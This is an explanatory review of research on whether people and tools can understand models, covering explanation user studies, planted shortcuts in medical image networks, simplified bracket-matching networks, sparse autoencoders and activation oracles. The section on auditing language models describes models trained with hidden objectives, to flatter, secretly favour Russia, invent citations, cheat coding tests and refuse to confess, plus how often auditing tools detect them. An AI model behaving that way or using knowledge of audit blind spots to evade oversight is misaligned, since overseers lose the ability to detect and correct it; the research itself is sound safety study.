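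Some participants had interactive explanations, which let them change a defendant's age or record, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. In principle, this lets people find out where a model goes wrong. But these participants weren't significantly more accurate than those with ordinary explanations, or less likely to agree with wrong predictions, on familiar or unfamiliar cases.

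In the two tasks about defendants, people nevertheless found the model's help more useful when it was interactive, another case where their opinions of an explanation didn't match its effect on their performance. Interaction also seemed to draw attention to personal characteristics. In the reoffending task, people who had used the interactive version were more likely to name race and sex as important to their decisions. In the pre-trial task, they were more likely to name age and less likely to name previous convictions, one of the three features most closely related to the outcome.

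Earlier interviews with 15 students suggest some reasons why interaction helped so little. Some students used the controls only when the researchers prompted them, and one understood how the controls worked but not what to do with them. Others rejected patterns that contradicted their expectations. For example, one model associated violent offences with keeping to the terms of release, and a student thought the association should be the other way round. Liu and colleagues suggest that people accused of serious crimes may be more careful because they have more to lose, but a student looking at a coloured bar might not think of this explanation.

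Everyone in Liu and colleagues' study who saw a model's predictions also saw explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations are better than predictions alone. It also measured people's own decisions, not how well they could predict the models, so participants may have learned the models' rules quite well and still not known when to overrule the models.

### Why knowing the rule may not reveal the error

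Chen and colleagues argue that this is unsurprising. Most explanations are derived from the model alone, so they can help people predict the model's output. But once people can see that output, such an explanation can't improve their knowledge of the right answer or the model's error unless they already know something about the task. They prove this on the assumption that the output is the best prediction the model can make from the input, in which case an explanation adds no information about the right answer beyond the output itself.

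In one thought experiment, an alien who understands no human language sorts articles by topic with help from a model. An explanation highlights "basketball" in an article that the model labels as sport. The alien can learn that the model associates this string of letters with sport, but can't tell whether it should. The formula for apartment prices shows that the number of bedrooms doesn't affect the prediction, but only someone who knows that three bathrooms are of little use in a one-bedroom apartment would see this as a warning sign.

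Chen and colleagues also tested how prior knowledge affects agreement with a model in an experiment with 242 people. Participants predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year from just their age and education. For each person, they saw the model's prediction and which feature was supposedly more important to it. For 106 participants, the features were called A and B, so they could not use what they knew about age or education. These participants agreed with 70.6 percent of the predictions, compared with 54.3 percent for those who saw the real names.

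In the second group, 70 people believed that income rises with age and education and that education matters more. When the prediction matched their expectations, they agreed 90.7 percent of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 83.6 percent if it highlighted age. The predictions were identical, so the difference came from the explanation. When the prediction went against their expectations, they agreed no more than 25 percent of the time.

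The experiment shows that people judge a model partly by whether its explanations match their beliefs. It can't show that prior knowledge helps people catch real errors, because the researchers made up the people, predictions and explanations, and there were no right answers. Judging a model this way works well if the beliefs are true of the case at hand, as with asthma and pneumonia. On unusual inputs, beliefs formed from ordinary cases may be wrong, and an explanation that fits them could make a bad prediction more convincing.

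### When people did correct a visible model

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* They showed 42 people an additive model that predicts hourly bike rentals. The researchers had deliberately trained it on too little data, so it contained some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. Participants could see a graph for every feature.

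Participants first worked through 16 practice cases and saw the correct answer after each. The researchers had chosen half of these cases because the model handled them badly. Participants then predicted the outcomes of new, similar cases. Their average error was 99 bikes, compared with 121 for the model, so they had partly corrected its mistakes. But in the apartment experiments, people would usually have done better to copy the model.

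Kruschel and colleagues also tested people's knowledge of the model's behaviour and of its errors separately. Participants correctly answered 48 percent of the questions about how the model behaved, compared with 20 percent expected by guessing. Even after practising on cases chosen to expose the model's weak spots, they correctly answered only 33 percent of the questions about where it made large errors, compared with 17 percent by guessing.

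Several things could explain why these people did better than those who priced apartments. The researchers told them that the model was imperfect and gave them practice with its mistakes, and most people know that few cyclists go out in a gale. The test cases also resembled the practice cases, so the experiment doesn't show that people could correct a kind of error they hadn't seen before. Everyone saw the graphs, so we can't tell whether the graphs helped or whether practice and common sense were enough. Half of the participants could ask a chatbot about the model, and they did no better than those who had written guidance.

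A larger experiment on the same kind of data did include people who could not see the model. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, randomly assigned 280 people to see either the graphs of an additive model or only its predictions. The graphs did not significantly affect people's accuracy or how often they chose to use the model. Of the 68 people who beat the model, 67 had access to its predictions, so people can do better than a model by combining its predictions with their own judgement. But accuracy was averaged over 20 predictions, so we can learn little from it about unusual cases.

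*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (July 2026) supports the idea that too much information can mislead people. The study used a discriminatory model that makes predictions about candidates for the bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer. Researchers gave some participants extra explanatory material that was correct but didn't help them judge whether the model was accurate or fair. As the title indicates, this material led people to support a model they had no good reason to trust.

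Almost all of these participants were laypeople or students. Experts should be better at recognising unusual cases and knowing the right answers, but this may not help them predict or control a model. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), 12 people who said they could diagnose skin diseases from images worked with a model that explained its predictions in terms of recognisable concepts, and they could change any concept they disagreed with. Seven of them made 93 changes in total, only 12 of which altered the model's prediction. This suggests that the concepts they changed had little influence on its diagnosis.

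## Whether people can find a rule they were not told to look for

Someone who checks a new model usually has to find out for themselves what it learned and whether it relies on a shortcut, because nobody can tell them.

It is hard to measure how well people can find an ordinary model's rule, because there is no known correct answer to check theirs against. Researchers therefore alter the training data so that a model learns a rule they chose, confirm that it did, and ask evaluators who don't know the rule to find it. For example, a researcher could plant the equal-count rule in a bracket network by adding strings such as `())(` to the training data and labeling them acceptable. The researcher would then know that an evaluator who reports the nesting rule is wrong. But a model can also have flaws that nobody planted, and an evaluator who finds one of those instead of the planted rule will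 still fail the test.

### Hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, trained networks to judge a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, grade arthritis from an X-ray of the knee, and name a dog's breed. They planted three shortcuts in the training images of one class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. For instance, they added the tag to the hand X-rays in the pre-puberty class, so a network could recognise that class by the tag rather than the bones.

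To confirm that a network used a shortcut, they calculated its spurious score. If s is the planted signal and j is the class that carried it in training, the score is

P(network assigns x with s added to class j | network assigns x to another class).

Suppose a network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to classes other than pre-puberty. If it classifies 180 of them as pre-puberty when the tag is added, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as relying on a shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

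They then compared explanations of the two kinds of network in three ways:

| Measure | Explanations compared | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Shortcut network's explanation of an image with the signal, and an ideal one that highlights only the signal | The method reveals the shortcut to someone who tests for it |
| Cause for concern | Shortcut and normal networks' explanations of images without the signal | The method gives no warning of an unknown shortcut |
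| False alarm | Normal and shortcut networks' explanations of images with the signal | The method may suggest a shortcut that the network doesn't use |

Four of the methods they tested produce saliency maps, a kind of heat map. For these, the scores measure how similar two maps look. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand X-rays, with guided backpropagation shown separately because it behaved differently from the other three:

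| Measure | Tag: three methods | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: three methods | Blur: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they did not reveal the blur even when the researchers tested for it. They also tended to highlight the tag when the network ignored it. For dog photographs, normal networks' maps of tagged images had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 with a map that highlights only the tag. Someone who suspected the tag could therefore have wrongly concluded that the network was using it as a shortcut.

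Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of ordinary images don't reveal an unknown tag. Their scores clearly support this only for guided backpropagation. The other three methods had similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's scale, so their maps did differ between the two kinds of network. But maps might also differ between two normal networks with different starting parameters, and an engineer with a single network has nothing to compare it with.

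They also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, they found no significant difference between shortcut and normal networks. Another method ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. For an image with a planted signal, more of the top-ranked training images contained that signal if the network used the shortcut. To learn from this, a user must choose an image with the signal and notice what the top-ranked images have in common.

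### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group that the network might rely on shortcuts and told the other group nothing. The table gives the median ratings:

| What people saw | Normal network, not told | Shortcut network, not told | Normal network, told | Shortcut network, told |
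|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group rejected the shortcut network without being told about possible shortcuts. After that warning, the network's median rating among people given concept scores fell from 3 to 2, and only that group rejected it. The warning did not change the median rating among people given heat maps or influential images. It also made people given concept scores, and people given no explanation, less willing to recommend the normal network.

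Adebayo and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't know what to look for. People who weren't told about the shortcut but saw heat maps or concept scores gave the shortcut network a median rating of 3, a point lower than the normal network, while people who saw only predictions rated both at 4. The explanations seem to have made people a little more doubtful, though a median rating of 3 would probably not stop a hospital from using a faulty network.

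### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations can contain a lot of information about an unknown shortcut even if people fail to notice it. They replaced the human evaluator with a classifier that receives one explanation and predicts whether it came from a network with a shortcut. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so guessing would score 50 percent. Unlike the measures used by Adebayo and colleagues, this score can be used to compare heat maps directly with other kinds of explanation.

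The shortcuts were a small square, a stripe and random noise. For each one, the researchers trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that did not, all on simple pictures of shapes. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 networks of each kind and then judged the other 30 of each.

| Explanation | Accuracy on flat shapes | Accuracy on 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
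| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On 3D shapes, the classifier still identified the networks from their heat maps at least 98 percent of the time, even when the pictures did not contain the shortcut and belonged to classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in these maps that a person could use.

However, the shortcut was not entirely unknown, because the classifier had learned from 140 networks labelled by whether they used it. An engineer checking a new model has no such collection. The classifier also gives only a yes or no, so it doesn't reveal what the shortcut is, and it may have recognised some other effect of training on altered images. Cardozo and colleagues accept that people often can't see the information, so their results are compatible with the study of 200 people. The results show that better tools might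 extract more from explanations, but not that current explanations help people find a shortcut.

### Audits of language models

Developers can plant an objective in a language model, as well as a shortcut, and train the model to hide that objective. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) with a model that tried to exploit known biases in a reward model, which scores answers during training. Teams who did not know about this objective then tried to find out what was wrong with the model by testing its behaviour, examining its internal activity and analysing its training data.

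*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without this access failed. One failure can't show how much the data mattered compared with the team's skill or luck. But the X-ray experiment illustrates why data would help. An engineer who looked through the training images would have found the hospital tag on the pre-puberty class without any explanation of the network.

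Teams of people can do such an audit only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, such as flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests and inventing citations. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models not to confess using two methods, producing 56 models. The agent questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

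| Tools available to the agent | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and samples of the model writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and many varied openings that the model's answers must begin with | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and internal changes meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

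The three best tools all use a second language model to produce varied prompts, and none examines the target model's internal activity. How the behaviour was planted in the model mattered about as much as which tool was used. Averaged over tools, audits succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2 percent of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Tools that read or change internal activity raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group but lowered it by almost 4 points on the hardest.

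A tool can also provide good evidence that the agent fails to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely passed the tests. A tool for reading the model's internal activity pointed to features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the same tool pointed to AI regulation, and the agent discovered the model's bias against it in 8 of 16 audits, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool.

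### Recovering an exact rule

An auditor who discovers that a model flatters users may still be unable to predict its next answer. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can find a rule exact enough to predict a model's decisions. The researchers trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model's planted rule used one to four of them. The agent saw ten of a model's decisions and wrote down a rule, which was then tested on new cases.

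Zhong and colleagues also controlled how the models explained their decisions. Some had learned to explain them accurately, some gave confident explanations based on irrelevant information, and others had no training in explanation. This matters because a tool that reads a model's internal activity can appear useful even when asking the model would have worked just as well.

| What the agent saw besides ten decisions | No trained explanation | Accurate explanation | Misleading explanation |
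|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Scores from relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Relevance patching, an attribution method, was the most useful tool when the model's explanations were missing or misleading. A simpler gradient-based method also helped, but the other internal tools did little or no better than the ten decisions alone. Their readings depended mostly on which piece of information was being examined rather than on whether the model used it.

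Accuracy depended heavily on the rule's complexity, which the averages don't show. For models without trained explanations, accuracy with relevance patching was 96.6 percent when the rule used one piece of information and 60.8 percent when it used four. Guessing would be right about half the time. The agents were better at finding which information mattered than at recovering the exact rule, so knowing what information a model uses may not be enough to predict its decisions well.

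### Skin images and rules that nobody planted

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues looked for rules that classifiers had learned on their own. The classifiers distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from marks that resemble it. An image-generating model altered each picture in ways that changed the classifier's answer, and dermatologists then described what was different.

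The published version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), describes this as a general way to audit medical classifiers. The classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists also use, such as pigment patterns, and partly on features that should not matter, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the picture's colour balance. In an account from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the researchers suggest that developers could use such findings to correct their products.

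The altered images showed the dermatologists the shortcut, so they did not have to guess it in advance. The method can also reveal features that are spread over the whole picture, such as colour balance, which a heat map can't easily show. But a generative model may change several features together, and then the images don't show which one changed the answer. The dermatologists found some undesirable features, just as doctors found the asthma rule in the pneumonia data, but they had no complete list to check against, so nobody can say how many they missed.

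### From planted rules to natural ones

Researchers can count how often people miss a rule that was planted, but planted rules may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a language model on one narrow behaviour often leaves traces unrelated to the current prompt. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model with a secret word, which an auditor could find by looking for concepts that were active just before the model answered but appeared nowhere in the conversation. The natural behaviours they studied usually depended on something in the prompt, so there was no unrelated concept to find. They suggest that this is why tools that had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours gave no advantage in their own tests.

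The result of an audit also depends on how researchers plant the rule. This is the main conclusion of *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), and Wang, Bau and Wallace investigated why in *How to train your model organism* (2026). They trained a general-purpose language model to show one of three biases when answering medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, treating young patients aggressively or giving Asian patients low doses. They had an AI agent audit 163 versions of the model. The racial bias was the easiest to find and the age bias the hardest.

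Wang and colleagues suspected that training had damaged some versions and made them unlike real models, so they measured how much of its original ability each version had kept. A tool that reads internal activity picked up more about the racial bias in versions that had kept more medical knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.49), but less about the gender bias in versions that had kept more conversational ability (−0.40). Making a model with a planted rule more realistic can therefore make the rule either easier or harder to find, so a simple discount can't correct for the difference.

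Zhong and colleagues reason that tools that struggle with simple planted rules are unlikely to cope with the harder problems in real models. That seems right for many tools, but some of the logit lens's failures on the models from *Pando* may have come from damage to those models. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models that regained the most general ability.

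Planted shortcuts are also usually strong. Adebayo and colleagues studied only networks that nearly always followed the shortcut or almost never did. A natural shortcut that changed a third of a network's answers would fall between their thresholds, and weak shortcuts may well be harder to notice. Studies of hidden objectives could instead make detection look harder than it is in ordinary models, because researchers deliberately train the models not to disclose their objectives, and an ordinary model may have no such training. Google DeepMind's interpretability team prefers to study normal language models where possible, though it accepts that specially built ones are sometimes useful.

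Karvonen and colleagues show that experiments can find some naturally occurring causes. Their agent ran 5 to 15 experiments on each surprising response. In the case with the misleading parameter names, the model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent replaced "max" and "min" with neutral letters. In another case, a model turned a comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". Each investigation cost about one or two dollars. The measured effects are reliable, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the agent's fuller explanations are probably partly wrong or incomplete.

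The search for an unknown rule starts when a response looks strange. But a network that recognises pre-puberty X-rays by their hospital tag gives correct, normal-looking answers while the tag is present, so nothing in its outputs would prompt an investigation.

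## Whether a simplified description holds beyond the data it was built on

Researchers have to simplify a network to describe it in a form people can read, and they usually choose what to leave out by examining the network on a sample of data. They drop the parts of its activity that make little difference on that sample, but those parts may still determine the output on inputs the sample didn't contain.

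For example, a researcher simplifying a network that follows the nesting rule could drop everything it stores about the order of the brackets. The simplified version would match the network just as well on familiar strings, but it would follow the equal-count rule instead.

### Simplified networks for nested brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested simplified descriptions on new inputs. They trained small Transformers to predict the next symbol in nested strings with twenty types of bracket and at most ten brackets open at once. After `([]`, for example, the only closing bracket that fits is `)`. Li and colleagues' networks instead accepted or rejected whole strings. Friedman and colleagues scored their networks on closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket.

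Each network had two layers with one attention head each, and its activity resembled an algorithm that earlier researchers had written by hand. The first layer's head attends to all the brackets so far and computes the depth, the number still open. The second layer's head attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. In `([]` the depth goes 1, 2, 1, so this head attends to `(`, the last opening bracket at depth 1.

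Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's head. At each position, the head computes a list of 32 numbers called a query, q, and compares it with a similar list for every position j so far, called a key, k(j). The attention to position j is

a(j) = e^(q · k(j)) / Σ e^(q · k(i)),

where the sum runs over all those positions. A position therefore receives more attention if its key matches the query. They tried three simplifications:

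- Keeping a few dimensions. A standard method finds the directions that account for most of the variation in the keys and queries across 1,000 training strings. The simplified network ignores all other directions.
- Clustering. A program sorts the keys and queries from the same strings into groups, and the simplified network replaces each one with the centre of its nearest group.
- All-or-nothing attention. The position with the highest score receives all the attention. This requires no sample of data.

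They then ran each simplified network and checked how often its predictions matched the original's. The structure of a string is its pattern of opening and closing brackets, regardless of bracket type.

| Test strings | Original network's accuracy | Agreement with four dimensions | Agreement with all-or-nothing attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures seen in training | 100% | nearly 100% | close |
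| New structures | nearly 100% | much lower | close |
| Deeper nesting than in training | about 75% | lower | lower |

An evaluator using four dimensions could predict the network's behavior almost perfectly on familiar structures but would wrongly expect the network to fail on many new ones. Clustering produced the same pattern.

Matching brackets always have an even number of brackets between them, and the keys and queries strongly reflect whether the depth is odd or even. The simplified networks kept this distinction but blurred the exact depth, so when they erred, they tended to attend to a bracket that was too early by an even number of positions. Directions that account for little variation can still matter. If one number ranges from −10 to 10 and another from −0.1 to 0.1, dropping the smaller one loses only about 0.01 percent of the variation, even if the network cannot distinguish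 depth 4 from depth 6 without it.

Distribution shift does not fully explain the gap between familiar and new structures. There are only 42 ways to nest ten brackets but more than nine million ways to nest thirty, so long structures almost never repeat. As a result, the test strings with familiar structures had at most 30 symbols and were much shorter than the training strings. Friedman and colleagues also drew fresh strings from the same source as the training data, which makes them in-distribution by the usual definition. Almost all had new structures, and the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with new structures. The simplified networks therefore disagreed with the original on ordinary strings from the training source, and the near-perfect agreement was measured on an unusually easy subset. Length does not fully explain the gap either, because agreement also fell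 on new structures of at most 32 symbols.

Deeper nesting is a clearer case of distribution shift. A version with eight dimensions failed on some strings at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly. A version with all-or-nothing attention differed from the original in the opposite direction, by being slightly more accurate. At these depths, the original often gave the right bracket the most attention, but more of its attention went to the other brackets.

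In a made-up example, the right bracket scores 3 and five others score 0, so the right one receives e³ / (e³ + 5), or 80 percent, of the attention. With forty others it receives only 33 percent, although it still has the highest score. All-or-nothing attention gives it 100 percent in both cases. An evaluator who trusted this simplification would overestimate how well the network copes with deep nesting, which is more dangerous than underestimating it if people then rely on the network.

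### The same test on computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger networks that predict the next character in computer code. They trained these networks on Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep, then simplified one attention head at a time by keeping only a few of its dimensions. They measured how often the simplified and original networks agreed on characters that the original predicted correctly.

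Agreement was consistently higher for Java than for JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the networks were not trained on. It did not fall noticeably for Java functions with deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, the surrounding text also helps predict the right bracket, so the network depends less on any one attention head.

The gap between Java and the other languages was largest for words that had already appeared in the function, such as variable names. Simplifying one attention head to 16 of its 64 dimensions reduced agreement on these words to 75 percent for Java and as low as 61 percent for other languages. The head seemed to copy earlier words, which requires attending to exactly the right place. The gaps were smaller for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which a network can often predict from nearby characters.

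In another task, networks turned short instructions into sequences of commands. Simplification caused no noticeable loss of agreement when the instructions used a verb in new combinations, and a small loss when the sequences were longer than in training. So the loss depends on the kind of shift, and seems worst where the network has to use one piece of information precisely. All these networks were small, and simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger errors than simplifying one head.

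### A theorem about every simplified explanation

A theorem from July 2026 makes a more general claim. Pan Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, argues that no single explanation that simplifies a model can stay accurate under every distribution. The theorem uses these terms:

- P is the familiar distribution of inputs, and L(f, P) is the average loss (a penalty for errors, between 0 and B) of a model f on it.
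- f_W is the true model and f_E is the model that the explanation amounts to. Their average losses on P differ by at most ε₀.
- A is a region of inputs where the explanation is wrong. On average, its loss there is at least δ higher than the true model's.
- λ is the share of extra inputs from A in the shifted data, which has the distribution P′ = (1 − λ)P + λP(· | A).

The theorem states that

L(f_E, P′) − L(f_W, P′) ≥ λδ − ε₀,

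while the true model's own loss changes by at most λB. The proof is short. The explanation's average excess loss on the shifted data is (1 − λ) times its excess on P, which is at least −ε₀, plus λ times its excess on A, which is at least δ.

To apply this to fidelity, we can take the network as the true model and count a loss of 1 whenever the explanation disagrees with it. Suppose the network follows the nesting rule, the explanation is the equal-count rule, and one familiar string in 1,000 has equal totals in the wrong order. The explanation is wrong on all of those strings and right on the rest, so δ = 1 and ε₀ = 0.001. If 10 percent of the shifted data consists of extra strings of this kind, then by the theorem the excess loss is at least 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.099. The exact excess loss is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 = 0.1009, so fidelity falls from 99.9 to about 90 percent. The shift is modest, since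 no group of strings becomes more or less common by more than ten percentage points.

However, the theorem applies only if the explanation is wrong somewhere because it has dropped something that affects the output. A description can be much shorter than a network and still match it everywhere, contrary to Pan Li's claim that anything simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. A network may have thousands of parameters, but if it follows the nesting rule perfectly, one sentence describes its outputs on every string.

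The theorem also doesn't show whether the damaging shift will ever happen. The person building the shifted data already knows which inputs the explanation gets wrong, whereas a real shift might make those inputs rarer. All-or-nothing attention stayed close to the original network on new structures and failed only on deeper nesting, so its reliability depended on the shift. The theorem covers only changes in how often familiar inputs appear. If the familiar source never produces `())(`, reweighting it won't either, so the theorem doesn't apply to shifts that introduce that input. Worst-case fitting is more practical in this respect, because it starts from a stated set of shifts that can include new inputs.

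Pan Li proposes combining many explanations and reports that this improved a language model's predictions, even on shifted data. But the combined explanation is also a simplification, so the same theorem applies to it if it is wrong on some region of familiar inputs.

### Sparse autoencoders on new data

Some of the tools researchers use to interpret networks learn from data themselves, so a shift can affect them even when the network copes well. The best-known example is the sparse autoencoder, which produces the kind of dictionary that Gurnee and colleagues used to study line breaks. It has two parts. An encoder turns the activity at one place in the network, h, into a long list of feature strengths, z, almost all of which are zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activity:

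ĥ = W z + b.

Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and b is a constant. Training adjusts both parts to make ĥ close to h on a sample of text while using few features at a time. Researchers then label each feature by reading the passages where it is strongest. Both the directions and the labels can therefore depend on the sample. A label that fits familiar text could fail on new text, just as some attention heads in the bracket networks changed role on unfamiliar strings.

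In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata points out that such a tool is a second model that approximates the network, so researchers end up studying the approximation. Cammarata thinks they can often avoid this because most of a network's own units are readable, but presents the idea as a working hypothesis.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested whether features from sparse autoencoders make probes more reliable when inputs differ from the training data. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's activity to detect something about the text. The paper compared probes that used these features with logistic regression applied directly to the activity. The eight tests included text in another language, altered names, cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and harder examples of grammar and logical entailment. Logistic regression generally did better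 on these tests. We would expect the opposite if the features captured concepts in a form that carries over to new text.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found more mixed results when it looked for features that show whether a question is answerable. Several features worked well on questions about equations, as did an ordinary probe, but results varied widely across the other new datasets, and only a few features did well on them. Features from an earlier layer also did much worse on the equations. A developer with only the original data would have had trouble knowing which feature to trust.

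These tests measure how well features detect a property of the text, not whether they describe the network's mechanism. A feature could detect the property poorly and still accurately show what the network uses. But someone who uses a feature's label to draw conclusions about new text is relying on the feature as a detector.

### Adapting a dictionary to a shift

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains geometrically why dictionaries fail on new data. A network's activity on one kind of text lies mostly along certain directions, and a dictionary learns those directions. On another kind of text, the activity may lie along different ones. Suppose familiar activity lies along a single line and new activity lies along a line at 30 degrees to it. A dictionary that has learned only the familiar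 line misses sin² 30°, or 25 percent, of the new activity's squared length.

They measure the mismatch with what they call the faithfulness gap,

Δ = ‖Π(new) − Π(dictionary)‖.

Here Π(new) is the projection onto the main directions of the new activity, Π(dictionary) is the projection onto the dictionary's main directions, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example, Δ is about 0.71 and the loss is Δ²/2. Lim and colleagues prove that, in general, the avoidable loss lies between two multiples of Δ². These multiples depend on how the new activity is spread across directions.

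The method reduces the gap in two steps. It first rotates the dictionary so that its main directions match those of the new activity, changing the dictionary as little as possible. It then refits the individual directions to rebuild the new activity, with penalties for moving far from the rotated version. The encoder stays the same, so each input still activates the same features with the same strengths. The method needs about 2,000 samples of new activity but no correct answers. It took less than three seconds on each of two small language models, while retraining a dictionary took up to about four hours.

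Lim and colleagues tested it on web text written after the models' training, on financial filings and on prompts designed to provoke false answers. To measure faithfulness, they removed the 32 most important features and recorded how much the model's score for its output fell. If the features really contribute to the output, the fall should be large. These are the results for GPT-2 small on the prompts designed to provoke false answers, with a transcoder, a similar tool that rebuilds the output of a network's feed-forward units from their input:

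| Version of the dictionary | Faithfulness gap | Effect of removing 32 features |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitting only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Both steps | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Both steps together also beat a dictionary retrained on new data, which scored 0.53, and the method matched or beat retraining in most other comparisons. Rotation alone closed the gap completely but made the features less faithful than before, so a poor match between directions can't be the whole problem, and a small gap doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. The gain was tiny on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, where the effect of removing features rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

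Adapting a dictionary can change what its features mean. In one case where GPT-2 predicted the word "American", Lim and colleagues compared the same three features before and after adaptation. Together, the original features favoured unrelated words over words for nationalities, with a score of −0.55. The adapted features, at the same strengths, favoured nationalities, with a score of 1.39. The new directions fit the prediction better, but a researcher who had labelled the features on familiar text would need to recheck the labels. Someone must also notice the shift in inputs and collect samples before the method can help.

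### Translating internal activity into text

A person still has to interpret a list of features. Newer tools use a language model to describe another model's activity in sentences. *LatentQA* trained a decoder to answer open-ended questions about this activity. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extended this by training a copy of the model under study to answer many kinds of question about a piece of activity, which the copy received in place of a word.

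The researchers tested whether the oracles worked beyond their training tasks by giving them seven sets of classification questions held out of training, such as identifying the topic of a news story or the language of a passage. The oracles did well with activity from only one position in the text. Untrained models did little better than guessing, though this may be partly because of how the questions were worded.

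This is good evidence that an oracle can handle new questions, but weaker evidence that it can explain how a model decides, because the topic and language are properties of the text. An oracle could answer by recovering the gist of the text from the model's activity, without detecting anything about the model's rule. A question about what a model believes is harder to check. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in a test or in real use. The researchers put the two options in both orders and averaged the results, in case the oracle favoured the last one.

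Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that researchers can train tools like these only on activity whose meaning they already know, such as activity from a prompt with known contents. This training data is narrow, so the tools have to generalise a long way when they describe anything else.

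Their alternative needs no known meanings. One copy of the model turns activity into a written description, and another turns the description back into activity. Training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can rebuild the original. The score is

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activity) / (average squared distance of the activity from its mean),

so 0 is no better than always guessing the mean and 1 is perfect. Both copies begin by learning from summaries of text, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the description still fails to account for 30 percent of the variation. As in the bracket networks, that missing part could be small and still decide what the model does on an unusual input.

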